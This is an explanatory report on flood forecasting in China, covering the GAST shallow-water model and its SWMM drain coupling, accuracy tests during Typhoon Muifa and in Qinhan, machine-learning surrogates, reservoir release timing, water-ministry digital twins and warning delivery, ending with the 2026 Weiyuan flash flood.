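*雨潮错峰组合下城市积涝过程特征模拟分析* (刘, 侯 and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's model of central Haishu, a district of Ningbo in Zhejiang, and shows what a run needs.

1. Drones scan the ground, and the team divides the map into squares 2 m wide, each with its own height.
2. Each square gets a land-use type, which sets how fast water soaks in and how much the surface slows it. In Haishu, grass absorbs 10 mm of rain an hour, and roads and buildings 3 mm.
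3. A second program, the Storm Water Management Model (SWMM), represents the main storm drains as 943 pipes, 960 junctions and 19 outlets.
4. The user supplies the water level at the outlets. Near the Yong River this rises and falls with the tide.
5. Rain, either measured or forecast, falls on every square.
6. GAST moves the water forward in short time steps and saves the depth and speed in each square. The arrival time is the first moment at which the depth passes a chosen limit, such as 15 cm.

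GAST and SWMM exchange water at the street drains. If the water in the pipe is below street level, street water pours in as if over a weir. Once the pipe has filled to above street level, the flow depends on the difference between the two water levels:

Q = m × A × √(2g × difference in level)

Q is the flow in cubic metres per second, A the area of the opening, g the acceleration due to gravity and m a coefficient between 0 and 1. If the water in the street is 20 cm higher than the water in the pipe, a drain with an opening of 0.2 m² and an m of 0.6 takes in about 0.24 m³ per second. When the difference shrinks to 5 cm, the drain takes in half as much. If the water in the pipe rises above the water in the street, the flow reverses and the drain floods the road.

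### The shallow water equations

Floodwater in a city is much wider than it is deep. GAST therefore ignores vertical movement and describes each place by one depth and an average speed in each of two horizontal directions. Hou, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *A graphics processing unit-based robust numerical model for solute transport*, set out the equations, along with another for pollutants carried by the water. With rain added, the equations for the water are

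∂h/∂t + ∂(hu)/∂x + ∂(hv)/∂y = i

∂(hu)/∂t + ∂(hu² + gh²/2)/∂x + ∂(huv)/∂y = −gh ∂z/∂x − C u √(u² + v²)

∂(hv)/∂t + ∂(huv)/∂x + ∂(hv² + gh²/2)/∂y = −gh ∂z/∂y − C v √(u² + v²)

The symbols mean the following:

- h is the depth of the water and t is time.
- x and y are distances in two directions at right angles, say east and north, and u and v are the water's average speeds in those directions.
- z is the height of the ground and g is 9.81 m/s².
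- i is the water added from above or removed from below: rain, minus what soaks in, minus what the drains take.
- C is the friction coefficient, equal to gn²/h^(1/3), where n is the Manning coefficient, a measure of how rough the surface is.
- ∂/∂t means the rate of change over time at a fixed place, and ∂/∂x and ∂/∂y the rates of change with distance.

The first equation expresses conservation of water, so the depth rises wherever more water flows in than out. The other two apply Newton's second law in each horizontal direction. Moving water carries momentum, deeper water pushes towards shallower water (the gh²/2 term), sloping ground speeds the flow up or slows it down, and friction always slows it. The model leaves out wind, the Earth's rotation and turbulent mixing.

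### Solving them square by square

GAST keeps an account of the water crossing each side of each square:

new depth = old depth + Δt × (inflow − outflow) / area + Δt × i

If 0.30 m³ of water per second enters a square 2 m on each side and 0.28 m³ per second leaves it, the depth rises by 0.24 × 0.02 / 4 = 0.0012 m, or 1.2 mm, in a time step Δt of 0.24 seconds. Rain falling directly on the square at 100 mm an hour adds less than 0.01 mm in the same step. Most of the water in a flooded underpass fell somewhere else, so a rainfall map is a poor guide to where flooding will occur.

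To calculate the flow between two neighboring grid cells, GAST treats their shared side as a tiny dam that has just vanished, with a different water depth and speed in each cell. An approximate formula, the HLLC solver, estimates how fast the resulting waves travel and how much water and momentum cross the side. The method handles abrupt fronts well, such as the wall of water below a broken dam, as well as boundaries between wet and dry ground.

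The program has to balance the slope term against the pressure term, or still water will start to flow. For example, if a still lake with its surface at 1 m covers two neighbouring squares with beds at 0 m and 0.5 m, the depths are 1 m and 0.5 m. The pressure term pushes water towards the shallow square with a strength of g × (1² − 0.5²)/2 = 0.375g. The slope term balances this if the program uses the average depth, which gives g × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375g. With the deeper square's depth, it would be 0.5g, and the lake would start flowing. City terrain is full of such steps, and small false currents at each one would make the map wrong. The team's method converts the slope term into flows across the sides of each square so that it balances the pressure.

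Friction depends heavily on the surface. On a steady slope, water reaches a speed of about

speed = h^(2/3) × √slope / n

In the Haishu model, the roughness coefficient n is 0.015 for roads and 0.121 for grass. At these values, water 10 cm deep on a 0.5% slope flows at about 1 metre per second on a road but only 0.13 metres per second on grass. Streets therefore act as fast channels in a city flood, and an error in n changes both when the water arrives and how deep it gets.

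### Short time steps and graphics processors

GAST has the same kind of time-step limit as a physics-based weather model. A disturbance in shallow water travels at √(gh) relative to the water, and in one step it must not cross more than part of a square:

Δt = 0.5 × Δx / (|u| + √(gh))

Here Δx is the width of a square and 0.5 is the safety factor that Hou and colleagues used in their tests. For 2 m squares and water 1 m deep moving at 1 metre per second, √(gh) is 3.13, so the time step is 0.5 × 2 / 4.13, or about 0.24 seconds. Simulating one hour of flooding then takes about 15,000 steps. A river 4 m deep flowing at 2 metres per second reduces the step to 0.12 seconds. If all squares share the same step, the river doubles the computation for the whole city. Halving the width of the squares multiplies the computation by eight, as it does in a weather model.

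Graphics processors (GPUs) suit this job because they contain thousands of small units that do the same calculation at once. Seitz, Kennedy and Ransom (2013) point out in *A GPU Implementation for Two-Dimensional Shallow Water Modeling* that a method of this type can update every square independently, since each new value depends only on values from the previous step. An ordinary processor (CPU) reads the terrain and the settings, copies them to the GPU's memory and collects the results.

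In one test by Hou and colleagues, the GPU took 3.865 seconds and the CPU 13.865, making the GPU 3.6 times as fast. In another, the GPU was 9.8 to 44.6 times as fast, depending on how fine the grid was. They saved results only at the end of each run, because copying data between GPU and CPU memory is slow. A forecasting office that wants a new map for every ten minutes of flood would lose some of this speed advantage.

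The team wrote its GPU code in CUDA, the programming platform of the American chipmaker Nvidia. Relying on CUDA is a weak point for a Chinese emergency system. In *基于国产 CPU/GPU平台的水动力模型异构并行计算*, 南, 施 and 于 (2025) say that China has trouble importing advanced chips and has lost access to CUDA. They built a shallow water model that runs across many Chinese-made processors and can handle grids of around 100 million squares.

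### How accurate GAST was during Typhoon Muifa

The best-known test of GAST came in September 2022, when Typhoon Muifa brought 367 mm of rain to Haishu. The district's flood platform, built around GAST, combined weather forecasts with live measurements to continually update its forecast of flooding over the next three hours. According to Sun, in a later assessment, the predicted risk matched the actual flooding at most locations, and the average error in maximum depth was 13%. Sun does not say how many measuring points the assessment used.

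The test by 刘 and colleagues has five. It covers 10:00 to 22:00 on 14 September 2022. 新民晚报 (2022) reported that Muifa was expected to land near Xiangshan, on Ningbo's coast, that evening.

| Place in Haishu | Measured maximum depth | GAST's maximum depth | Error, as a share of the measured depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danisha | 0.29 m | 0.26 m | −10% |
| Tuyuan estate | 0.54 m | 0.52 m | −4% |
| 46 Xibei Street | 0 | 0 | – |
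| Shangshu Street | 0.41 m | 0.45 m | +10% |
| Guangren | 0.68 m | 0.78 m | +15% |

The paper gives the Guangren error as 12.8% because it divides by the simulated depth there, but by the measured depth everywhere else. The average error over the four wet places is just under 10%. So the published figure closest to Sun's 13% is the maximum error, not the average. Either the article refers to a different assessment, or somebody confused the maximum with the average.

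A bigger difference is that 刘 and colleagues gave GAST measured rainfall, so their test shows how well the model calculates the movement of water once the rainfall is known. A real flood forecast also includes errors in the predicted rainfall. An average error of 13% is good for a test with measured rainfall, but would be remarkable if the model had used forecast rainfall.

The researchers also checked how the water rose and fell at two of the places, using the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency:

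NSE = 1 − Σ(o − s)² / Σ(o − ō)²

where o is an observed depth, s the simulated depth at the same time and ō the average of the observations. A perfect simulation scores 1, and a constant forecast of the average depth scores 0. GAST scored 0.87 at Danisha and 0.73 at Shangshu Street.

Tests elsewhere gave similar results. *基于 K 近邻和水动力模型的城市内涝快速预报* (潘, 侯 and colleagues, 2023) compared GAST's depths with measurements from three places in three storms in Qinhan, a new district of Xianyang near Xi'an. It reports errors of no more than 10%, but its figures include a computed depth of 0.51 m where the measured depth was 0.45 m, an error of 13%. *GAST-SWMM耦合数值模型在大尺度城区致涝风险评估中的应用* (银, 侯 and colleagues, 2024) reports errors below 6% for known flood spots in Yinchuan, where the model covers 310 km².

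Sun's general claim that GAST keeps errors in the key quantities within 15% is therefore believable for water depth at places known to flood, when the model is given measured rainfall. The tests provide little evidence of its accuracy elsewhere on the map, because wrongly predicting floods on a hundred streets without gauges would not change the measured error. The Haishu and Qinhan comparisons also leave out the water's speed, which affects whether a person can stand up in it. The team that built the model carried out all of the tests.

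### The 30-second run

Sun says GAST can simulate a flood on more than 3 million squares within 30 seconds. The claim means little without the length of the simulated flood, which the article doesn't give. Simulating six hours of flooding that fast would be extraordinary, but simulating only ten minutes would be of little use.

The Qinhan study allows a rough check, since its grid of 2,821 by 1,305 squares comes to about 3.7 million. These are the running times:

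| Storm | Length of the storm | GAST | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2022 | 3.5 hours | 1,485 seconds | 17.0 seconds |
| 10 October 2021 | 5 hours | 1,842 seconds | 17.2 seconds |
| 4 October 2021 | 7 hours | 3,701 seconds | 17.0 seconds |

At the speed of the March run, 30 seconds of computing on 3 million squares would cover only about five minutes of flood. Newer chips are faster, but simulating three hours in 30 seconds would require running about 35 times faster. The surrogate took 17 seconds on a slightly larger grid. Sun attributes the 30-second figure to GAST itself, but it probably describes a surrogate. If so, the physics-based model's accuracy and the surrogate's speed come from different calculations.

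### Training a surrogate on simulated floods

侯, 潘 and 陈 (2024), in *基于AI的洪涝过程快速模拟预报方法及应用*, describe the general method. They build a GAST model of the area, simulate floods from many different storms, store the results in a library and train a machine-learning program to link the rain to the flood. In an emergency, only the trained program has to run. They report that it is 300 to 400 times as fast as the physics-based model at similar accuracy. In Qinhan, the speedup was 87 to 218 times.

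The Qinhan surrogate uses one of the simplest methods there is, K-nearest neighbours. It describes each storm by its heaviest rain over one, two and three hours (and by the three-hour figure again as a total and an average), looks for the K most similar storms in the library, and averages their floods. Suppose a forecast storm has 30 mm in its wettest hour and 55 mm in its wettest three hours. One storm in the library had 28 and 50 mm and left 0.30 m of water on a certain street. Another had 33 and 60 mm and left 0.42 m. Their distances from the new storm are

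√(2² + 5²) ≈ 5.4 and √(3² + 5²) ≈ 5.8

They are almost equally close, so the surrogate predicts about 0.36 m.

The surrogate's prediction is an average of floods in its library, so it can't exceed the worst of them, even if the new storm brings far more rain. The Qinhan library holds 100 storms. Eighty are artificial, based on simulations of storms expected once in 2, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 years, and the other 20 are measured or forecast storms from the area. For a once-in-200-years storm, this surrogate would always predict too little water. It shares this weakness with the AI weather models, which also struggle with record rain. GAST has no such limit, because its equations hold at any depth.

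The accuracy test did not come near that limit. At the three places, the surrogate's depths were off by 8% on average and GAST's by 9%. Since the surrogate only imitates GAST, its slightly lower error must be luck. All three storms were also light, with at most 10.6 mm of rain in their wettest hour, about half of what the district's storm formula gives for an hour of rain expected every two years. The test did not measure the surrogate's accuracy in rain heavy enough to justify an evacuation.

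The Qinhan surrogate also gives no arrival times, because it predicts only the flood at its peak. It treats two storms with the same rainfall totals as identical, even if one soaks the north of the district and the other the south. Most of its artificial storms follow the Chicago pattern, a standard shape in which rain builds to a single peak and fades. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026) criticise this pattern in *Analysis of urban-scale typhoon precipitation characteristics and spatiotemporal patterns*, a study of typhoon rain in Ningbo, because it ignores how unevenly such rain falls across a city. They consider this a key reason why flood defences fail in extreme typhoon rain.

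The library also reflects the city only as it was when the floods were simulated. If engineers build an underpass or install a large pump, somebody has to simulate the floods again. Running 100 storms at about 25 minutes each takes nearly two days of computing, which is too long during a typhoon, though easy to fit into a winter.

Neural networks can remove some of these limits. *基于 UNet-KAN-SR 模型的城市积涝高效智能预报* (陈, 李 and colleagues, 2026) describes one for Beijing's new administrative district that predicts how a flood will develop over the next three hours and finishes within three minutes. Training it to predict a detailed map of the whole area would take too much GPU memory, so one part of the network predicts a coarse flood map and another uses the terrain to add detail. Its typical depth error was 9 cm, and its hit rate was 0.86. An error of 9 cm matters little in a metre of water, but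 it can make the forecast wrong about whether a ground-floor flat will flood.

In *融合 ResNet-18 与水动力模型的洪水演进快速预测*, 童, 詹 and colleagues (2026) trained a network to imitate a hydrodynamic model of a stretch of river in the Huangbai basin. The network runs over 300 times as fast as the model. Across 240 test cases, its average error in depth was 3.3 cm and its root-mean-square error was 9.0 cm. This wide gap means most errors were tiny and a few were large, perhaps at the edge of the flood, where a grid square is either wet or dry.

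Both figures for the river measure how closely the network matches a simulation rather than a real flood. Hou's team also compared its flash-flood surrogate with a simulation in *基于机器学习的山洪灾害快速预报方法* (周, 侯 and colleagues, 2022), and found errors below 5% in average depth and speed. If the simulation is 15% off, a network that matches it perfectly will have the same error.

### How errors in the rain forecast grow

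A flood forecast depends on how much rain is left after some soaks into the ground or drains away. Suppose the ground and drains can remove 40 mm an hour. If 50 mm of rain falls in an hour, 10 mm stays on the surface. If 60 mm falls, 20 mm stays, so a fifth more rain doubles the floodwater.

GAST shows the same effect in Changzhi, a city in Shanxi. In *城市下穿通道积涝特征及其成因分析*, 许, 侯 and colleagues (2025) compared a storm expected every five years with one expected every hundred. At four flood-prone places, the peak volume of water rose by 60%, 266%, 293% and 1,281%. Under the storm formula for Haishu, a hundred-year storm is only 65% more intense than a five-year one, though Changzhi's ratio will differ. The increase was larger in underpasses than on ordinary roads, because water runs into underpasses from all sides and can leave only through the drains or a pump.

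Rain forecasts are often wrong by more than a fifth. The Qinhan team compared forecasts from a Chinese regional physics-based model with the rain that fell, and then applied a statistical correction:

| Storm | Measured rain | Original forecast | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 October 2021 | 18.8 mm | 33.7 mm | 22.0 mm |
| 10 October 2021 | 15.0 mm | 21.5 mm | 15.4 mm |
| 12 March 2022 | 20.6 mm | 33.5 mm | 25.5 mm |

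The original forecasts were 43 to 79% too high. The team fitted the correction to data from 2016 to the end of 2021, which includes both October storms, so only the March storm is a fair test. The corrected forecast for that storm was still 24% too high. That figure is doubtful, because the formula printed for January to March would turn 33.5 mm into about 3 mm, presumably because of a misprint.

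The forecasts are also much coarser than the flood map. That weather model has a 10 km grid, so one rainfall value covers a million of Qinhan's 10 m squares. It gives rain in three-hour totals, which the team spreads over the hours according to the Chicago pattern. The map can show water street by street even though the forecast doesn't specify which street the rain will hit. *洪水预报，是如何实现的？* (People's Daily, 2026) describes the 1 km forecasts that the water ministry feeds into its own flood models. These forecasts reduce the mismatch but reach only six hours ahead.

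On the coast, the timing of the rain matters too. 刘 and colleagues simulated a fifty-year storm in Haishu at high tide. When the heaviest rain coincided with the peak of the tide, the peak flow through an outlet near the Yong River was half what it was when the rain came first. A forecast with the right amount of rain at the wrong hour can therefore still get the drainage badly wrong. (The paper's figures for the flooded area are unusable, because a slip in the units makes them larger than the whole of Zhejiang.)

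Running the flood model on an ensemble of rain forecasts would show how much this uncertainty affects the water depth on each street. Averaging the forecasts first can underestimate the flooding. If three equally likely forecasts give 20, 40 and 90 mm of rain in an hour and the city can remove 40 mm, the floodwater is 0, 0 and 50 mm, or about 17 mm on average. The average rain, 50 mm, would leave only 10 mm. In Qinhan, fifty runs like the March one would take GAST almost 21 hours and the surrogate about 14 minutes. This may be the best use of a surrogate, because rough results for fifty possible storms are more useful than a precise result for one storm that will probably not happen as forecast.

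### Blocked drains and old maps

Even with good rain data, a flood forecast will be wrong if the model has the wrong information about the city. In the example above, if leaves cut the removal rate from 40 to 20 mm an hour, a 50 mm storm would leave 30 mm of floodwater instead of 10 mm, the same effect as an extra 20 mm of rain. A similar problem occurred at one of the three Qinhan sites in March 2022, when water could not flow freely out of the main drain's outlet. Pressure built up in the pipe and pushed water onto the street, which a mobile pump needed about two hours to clear. SWMM can represent a blocked outlet, but only if someone reports the blockage.

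Many cities do not have complete records of their pipes. In *城市暴雨洪涝全过程模拟及其在洪涝风险评估中的应用*, 臧, 刘 and colleagues (2026) modelled a river basin in Shenzhen by combining a full simulation of the drains with two simplified versions for areas where data were missing. Their model was 0.37 m off at a river gauge in the test. In *基于复杂高密度管网结构优化技术的银川城区排水过程高效模拟方法*, 栾, 侯 and colleagues (2023) found that deliberately removing the smallest branches of Yinchuan's network changed the results only slightly, but this finding does not apply to missing main pipes.

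An error in the terrain map causes an error of about the same size in the depth GAST calculates. Standing water has a level surface, so if the map puts a road 20 cm too high, the forecast depth there will be about 20 cm too low. If the real depth is 30 cm, the forecast will be 10 cm, and a driver might reasonably decide to drive through. If a road has been lowered or an embankment built since the last survey, the error can be far larger because the water may take a different route.

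Finer squares help only if the survey is good enough, and they take longer to compute. The team chose 10 m squares for Qinhan as a compromise between detail and speed. With 5 m squares, the March simulation would have taken about 3.3 hours, almost as long as the 3.5-hour storm. With 2 m squares, as in Haishu, it would have taken more than two days. Haishu's model can use squares that small because it covers a much smaller area.

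### Where GAST is in use

For Xi'an, the team built a model from the authorities' terrain and drainage data and its own field surveys. When a new rain forecast arrives, the system maps which roads are likely to flood and when. In Qinhan, GAST is part of the district's rain and flood platform. During a rainstorm warning in July 2022, the authorities used its results to switch from routine inspections to watching the places most likely to flood, and they changed their emergency pumping plans. Sun does not report whether those places then flooded.

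The university also has an evacuation simulator for Xiaozhai, a district of Xi'an. Visitors put on virtual-reality headsets, see the water rise around them and follow instructions to higher ground. The simulator is used to train people, not to forecast floods.

GAST is also used in the mountains and below dams. Flash floods cause about 70% of the deaths and disappearances in China's floods each year, according to 田, 章 and colleagues (2026) in *AI大模型在山洪灾害风险辨识与预警中的应用探讨*. A surrogate's speed matters more for these floods than for floods in a city because they leave so little time, but gauges are scarcer in the mountains, so errors are harder to notice.

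GAST can simulate both the sudden collapse and the gradual breach of a dam. For a reservoir like the two that failed in Guangxi, it can compute which villages the water will reach and how soon, but the user has to enter when the dam gives way and how wide the gap is. It cannot predict whether the dam will hold. Reservoir operators can still simulate the worst case for each dam before the rainy season and keep the maps ready. A simulation that takes an hour to run is fast enough for this.

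## How forecasts reach forecasters, reservoir operators and residents

A flood map or typhoon forecast prevents damage only if someone acts on it in time. In China, weather forecasters issue the warnings, water authorities forecast the rivers and run the reservoirs, and local governments move people out of danger. AI programs now help at each of these steps and have made many of the calculations far faster, but evidence that this has saved lives is much harder to find.

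### How a model enters service

As the CMA rolled out Fengqing, its global AI model, nationwide in 2025, it was also piloting versions in regions including Hebei, Zhao reported. Forecasters use Fengqing alongside physics-based models. Regional pilots are useful because a model that does well on average can still do badly in one place. Lu Bo of the Xiong'an institute told Zhao that flood-season rain in southern China is often long-lasting and fairly stable, while northern storms are more sudden and uneven.

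The ensemble version then went through an operational review, in which a panel of experts questioned its developers. According to 赵, passing means that the system meets the conditions for daily use. Putting it into operation is a separate step. The national supercomputing network announced on 17 October 2026 that this had also happened, as 观点新媒体's *风清AI气象预报系统V1.0投入运行 全球有效预报时效达11天* (2026) reported.

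A new model is worth adopting if it improves on what forecasters already have for some purpose, even if it doesn't replace the old models. Zhang Xiaowen, who leads the team behind the nowcasting model Fenglei, told Zhao that the model predicts rain of more than 50 mm an hour markedly better than the CMA's existing products. That is the right comparison for deciding whether to adopt it, although Zhao's article gives no scores.

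The CMA's long-term policy also keeps both physics-based and AI models. On 18 December 2025 it published a forecasting strategy for 2025–2035, which aims to treat air, oceans, land, ice and living things as one connected system. By 2035 the CMA wants to run a global model with a grid spacing of about a kilometre and local models with one of about 100 metres. *确定2035年目标!我国发布地球系统预报发展战略* (刘, 2025) reports that Gong Jiandong, who heads the CMA's centre for numerical prediction, described the goal as a system in which physics-based models and AI complement each other and merge. The strategy also provides for a centre to turn research results into working tools. Its priorities for the first five years are to put a new generation of forecasting models into daily use and to build a common framework for the AI models (环球网's *中国气象局:到2035年建成自主可控、国际先进的地球系统预报体系*).

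A physics-based model needs far more computing on a kilometre grid than on a coarser one, so the CMA will probably need AI to make such detailed forecasts practical, at least if it wants ensembles of them.

In July 2026 a CMA meeting on AI concluded that the industry was moving from building models to using them. Xinhua reported that the administration wants exemplary AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, for observation, forecasting, public services and office work. It also wants national and provincial bureaus to jointly build and share tools, and it plans to set AI standards. Common accuracy tests would be the most useful standard, especially for the nowcasting models.

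The CMA issued a disaster plan for 2026–2030 on 30 June. The plan calls for a new short-range warning system, a single national map of weather risks and better delivery of warnings over the "last mile" to the public, according to *《国家气象灾害防御规划（2026—2030年）》出台* (高, 2026). A separate plan for weather observation calls for warnings of severe local weather to come more than 50 minutes ahead by 2030, Xinhua reported in August.

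The national average for severe thunderstorms was already 48 minutes in 2025. If the two figures measure the same thing, the target would add little more than two minutes in five years. That may be realistic, given how short-lived most thunderstorms are. The observation plan also commits 14 ministries and four state companies to common standards and shared data. This could help more than a better network would, because railways and water bureaus may have gauges where the weather service has none.

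### At the forecaster's desk

Zhang Fanghua, the National Meteorological Center's chief forecaster, compared her job to a doctor's at a press event that Xinhua covered in October 2026. She said the observations are the atmosphere's check-up, and the forecaster uses several tools to make a diagnosis.

Diagnosis is hardest when the models disagree. Around midnight on 5 August, rain varied sharply between the mainland districts of Xiamen. Ye Longbin told Xiamen Daily that the physics-based model captured how the terrain strengthened the storms there, while the AI forecast was smoother. He trusts AI more for the subtropical high and physics-based models more for local downpours. This is a sensible starting point, but it would have misled him that same week, when some AI models wrongly predicted that Dolphin would turn north. Forecasters therefore have to check each time whether the situation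 resembles those in which a model has done well, rather than always relying on the same kind of model for the same kind of question.

Shanghai's weather bureau has given its forecasters a typhoon assistant that answers questions in ordinary language. It draws on satellite and radar data, the storm's current position and the available forecasts. By July 2026 it had been in practical use for two years. When a CCTV reporter asked it when Typhoon Bavi would affect the city most, it gave the storm's position and forecast track and named 11 to 13 July as the main period.

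Mao Mao, deputy head of the city's observatory, described what the forecasters have to judge as a typhoon approaches:

| Time ahead | Forecasters' judgement |
|---|---|
| Two days | Where the typhoon will land, how strong the wind and rain will be, and when to issue each level of warning |
| One day | The effects on each subdistrict and town |
| Six hours | Which areas need the closest attention |

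An assistant can collect most of the material for these judgements. Zhejiang's Storm Sentinel automatically produces landfall probabilities and risk assessments, and Beijing's Lingxi, launched in July 2025, adds recommendations based on the city's past extreme weather. But whether a 20% chance of landfall justifies a red warning also depends on the expense and disruption the warning would cause and how many people are exposed, and somebody has to be accountable for the decision.

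Combining forecasts into a single answer can also hide disagreement between models. On 3 August, some models forecast that Dolphin would reach Zhejiang and others that it would move towards Korea. An assistant that combined these forecasts into one track might have put the storm in between, where no model had predicted it would go, and a forecaster in a hurry would not have seen that the models disagreed. The assistants should therefore show the individual forecasts beside their summary, as the CMA's satellite model shows the images behind its typhoon reports.

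### When to empty a reservoir

Before a storm, reservoir operators in Ningbo may need to release water to make room for the flood. But water is fairly scarce there, and the city may run short afterwards if they release too much.

An invented reservoir shows how the timing works. It has 20 million cubic metres of free space, and forecasters expect a storm to bring 35 million. The operators must make room for another 15 million, and the river below can safely carry a release of 250 cubic metres per second:

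notice needed = (expected inflow − free space) / release rate = 15,000,000 / 250 = 60,000 seconds

The operators need about 17 hours' notice to release the water before the flood begins. They could manage with less if they kept releasing water after it begins, but the extra water would then enter the river when it is already high. A 45-minute storm warning comes too late for this decision, while a good forecast from the day before is enough.

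The reservoir collects water from 500 km² of land, which soaks up the first 50 mm of rain. If the forecast 120 mm falls, 70 mm should run off, which gives the 35 million cubic metres of inflow. If only 100 mm falls, 50 mm runs off and the inflow is 25 million cubic metres. A rain forecast that was 20% too high has therefore made the inflow forecast 40% too high.

| Rain that falls | Inflow | Room after the release | Result |
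|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mm | 25 million m³ | 35 million m³ | 10 million m³ of space left empty |
| 120 mm | 35 million m³ | 35 million m³ | Exactly full |
| 140 mm | 45 million m³ | 35 million m³ | 10 million m³ too much |

In the first case, the operators needed to release only 5 million cubic metres, so they wasted 10 million. The wasted water would supply a city of a million people for 50 days at 200 litres per person per day. In the last case, the operators must release the same amount, 10 million cubic metres, during the flood, or the reservoir will rise above its safe level.

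Better information during the release reduces the waste. After six hours, the operators have let out 5.4 million cubic metres. If a new forecast gives 100 mm of rain, they can stop at once and waste only 0.4 million cubic metres.

Ningbo's dispatching software is built for this kind of correction. Running a complete flood-control scenario for the Yongjiang basin used to take five to ten minutes and now takes five to ten seconds, according to Global Times. The software uses rain forecasts and water levels to update its advice every five minutes. It calculates how much water to release, how much can be stored later and how much room will remain when the flood peaks. A digital twin covers the city's 16 large and medium-sized flood-control reservoirs together. This computer copy of the basin takes in live data and lets operators try out decisions.

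The new model's speed is useful because it lets operators compare more possibilities. It can run 30 to 60 scenarios in each five-minute cycle, while the old model can run one at most. An ensemble of 50 rain forecasts would take four to eight minutes instead of four to eight hours, so the operators could see how often each plan wastes water and how often it causes a flood. The minutes saved on a single calculation hardly matter, because ten minutes of release at 250 cubic metres per second comes to 150,000 cubic metres, or 1% of what the invented reservoir has to let out.

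Managing the reservoirs together matters because they share rivers. If two of them each release 250 cubic metres per second into a channel that can carry only 400, they will flood the town the operators are trying to protect. One reservoir may have to cut its release to 150, and it would then take almost 28 hours to let out 15 million cubic metres. With just three possible release rates for each reservoir, 16 reservoirs have 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, combinations. Testing them all at five seconds each would take nearly seven years, so the software or the operators must choose which plans to try.

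Global Times gives no figures for the fast model's accuracy, or for the water saved or flooding avoided since Ningbo adopted it. The software assumes each dam is safe, so a tool like this would not have revealed the weak dams in Guangxi.

### The water ministry's digital twins

The Ministry of Water Resources is extending the same approach to whole river basins. CCTV reported as Dolphin approached that more than 50 models of run-off and river flow run around the clock on data from 158,000 reporting stations. Each day the ministry forecasts how high more than 5,800 rivers will rise, when they will peak and when they will fall again.

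A system called HydroMPM simulates 72 hours of flooding in the northern Pearl River basin in three minutes, according to CRI's *KI-Technologie verändert Chinas Hochwasserbekämpfung* (2026). At this speed, water managers can test about 20 plans in an hour, such as holding back water at one dam for six more hours or opening a flood storage area earlier. The third day of such a simulation depends heavily on rain that has not yet fallen, so its error can be large even if the model calculates the flow well.

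CRI also reports that digital twins have helped hold back more than 81 billion cubic metres of floodwater in recent years and protect over 1,700 towns and cities from flooding. The dams held the water back, and operators would have closed many of the gates even without a digital twin. To measure how much the digital twins added, the ministry would have to estimate what operators would have done with the older tools, and CRI gives no such estimate.

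The season's output is just as hard to interpret. By late July 2026 the ministry had issued 549,000 flood forecasts and 2,437 water-level warnings. At 5,800 rivers a day, 549,000 forecasts would take about 95 days, so the total mainly shows that the system ran every day. A forecaster would want to know how many of the 2,437 warnings preceded a real flood and how many floods came without a warning.

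In Zhejiang, the provincial water department used its digital twin to simulate rain and floods from the forecasts for Dolphin. Within two minutes, the system produced a plan showing which places to evacuate and how many people to move, so officials can redo the plan whenever the forecast track changes. Errors in the rain forecast or terrain map still lead to errors in the plan, and the system can count only the people in its records, which may not include tourists or seasonal workers.

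In November 2026, the operator of the South-to-North Water Diversion, a system of canals that supplies nearly 200 million people, presented the second version of Tianhe, a large language model that works with live data and scientific models. During floods, it takes in data from 27 satellites and 237 weather radars, and assessments of rain and river levels now take minutes instead of hours, according to Xinhua's *China's mega water diversion project upgrades its "smart brain"* (2026). It also tracks the spread of pollution and algae and suggests which gates to open.

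A language model is good at collecting information from many systems and writing a readable report, but it is a poor substitute for the equations that describe water flow. The safest design would have the scientific models calculate every number and let operators trace each suggestion back to one of those models. Xinhua mentions that the models are combined but reports no test of how often the gate advice was right.

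### From the weather bureau to the public

When Shanghai's weather bureau expects severe weather over a large area, it sends an advance notice to government departments and key organisations, but not to residents, before it issues a formal warning. Yu Chunxin of the city's emergency management bureau told CCTV that the notice gives recipients time to prepare. Eight departments, including the weather and emergency management bureaus, set up a direct link among themselves.

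The bureau now sends these notices six hours ahead instead of four. CCTV credits the nowcasting model Yushi, but Yushi's rainstorm warnings come only 45 minutes ahead, so longer-range models must supply much of the six-hour forecast. The notice is likely to be less precise than the warning that follows, which is acceptable for cheap precautions such as calling in pump crews. The extra two hours help if the six-hour forecasts are as reliable as the four-hour ones were, but CCTV gives no false-alarm rate for either.

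Forecasters in Zhangzhou, a city in Fujian, issue warnings 12, six and two hours ahead, narrowing the area each time. Cai Yiyou, deputy head of a district weather bureau there, said at the October press event that people need to know where the rain will fall and when to leave, and that shouting "it's going to rain" is no use. When Typhoon Gaemi passed in 2024, Pinghe county received a month's worth of flood-season rain in three days. The weather service issued a red rainstorm warning and sent messages that took over the phone screens of flood-prevention officials. More than 3,000 people moved to safety.

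This is good evidence that a clear, timely warning helps officials act. It does little to show that AI helped, because Cai credited the staged warnings and the phone messages, and both could have been based on a conventional forecast.

Some users act on short-range forecasts without any order from the government. The ferry to Meizhou, an island in Fujian, is the only route there and carries millions of passengers a year. Its general manager, Chen Zhong, told Fujian Daily that the ferry operator uses short-range warnings to decide when to stop and restart sailings. For such a business, a better forecast of when the danger will end is almost as useful as a forecast of when it will begin. The ferries were busy again on the afternoon of 10 August, as Dolphin moved away.

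### The flood in Weiyuan

At about 2 p.m. on 26 July 2026, a short, intense rainstorm sent a flash flood down a gully in Weiyuan county, in the north-western province of Gansu, and trapped tourists camping nearby. The flood killed 25 people and injured 23, according to the emergency management ministry's notice *国家防灾减灾救灾委员会对甘肃定西渭源县双石门沟“7·26”重大山洪灾害调查评估挂牌督办* (2026).

CCTV reported that the provincial water department raised the flood response for Dingxi, the city that includes Weiyuan, from level IV to level II at 7 p.m., five hours after the flood. The county government told Xinhua that it activated level I, the highest level, after the disaster had happened.

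Gansu renewed an orange warning for flash floods, the second-highest level, that day, 26 July, according to a headline on 每经网, a business news site. The wording implies that there was an earlier warning, but does not show when it began, whether it covered the gully or whether anyone passed it on to the campers. Nobody can tell whether the forecast failed or the warning did not get from the weather bureau to the campsite until Gansu publishes the findings of the inquiry, which the national disaster committee is supervising.

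A better forecast may not be enough if the response takes too long. Suppose a model detects a dangerous storm 45 minutes before the flood. A forecaster takes ten minutes to confirm it, an official takes ten to order an evacuation, the message takes 15 to reach campers, and they need 15 to climb to safety. The total is 50 minutes, five too many, and people die. An older model that gave 30 minutes' warning would have left them 20 minutes short. If a siren or phone alert cuts the delivery time from 15 minutes to five, everyone gets out with five minutes to spare.

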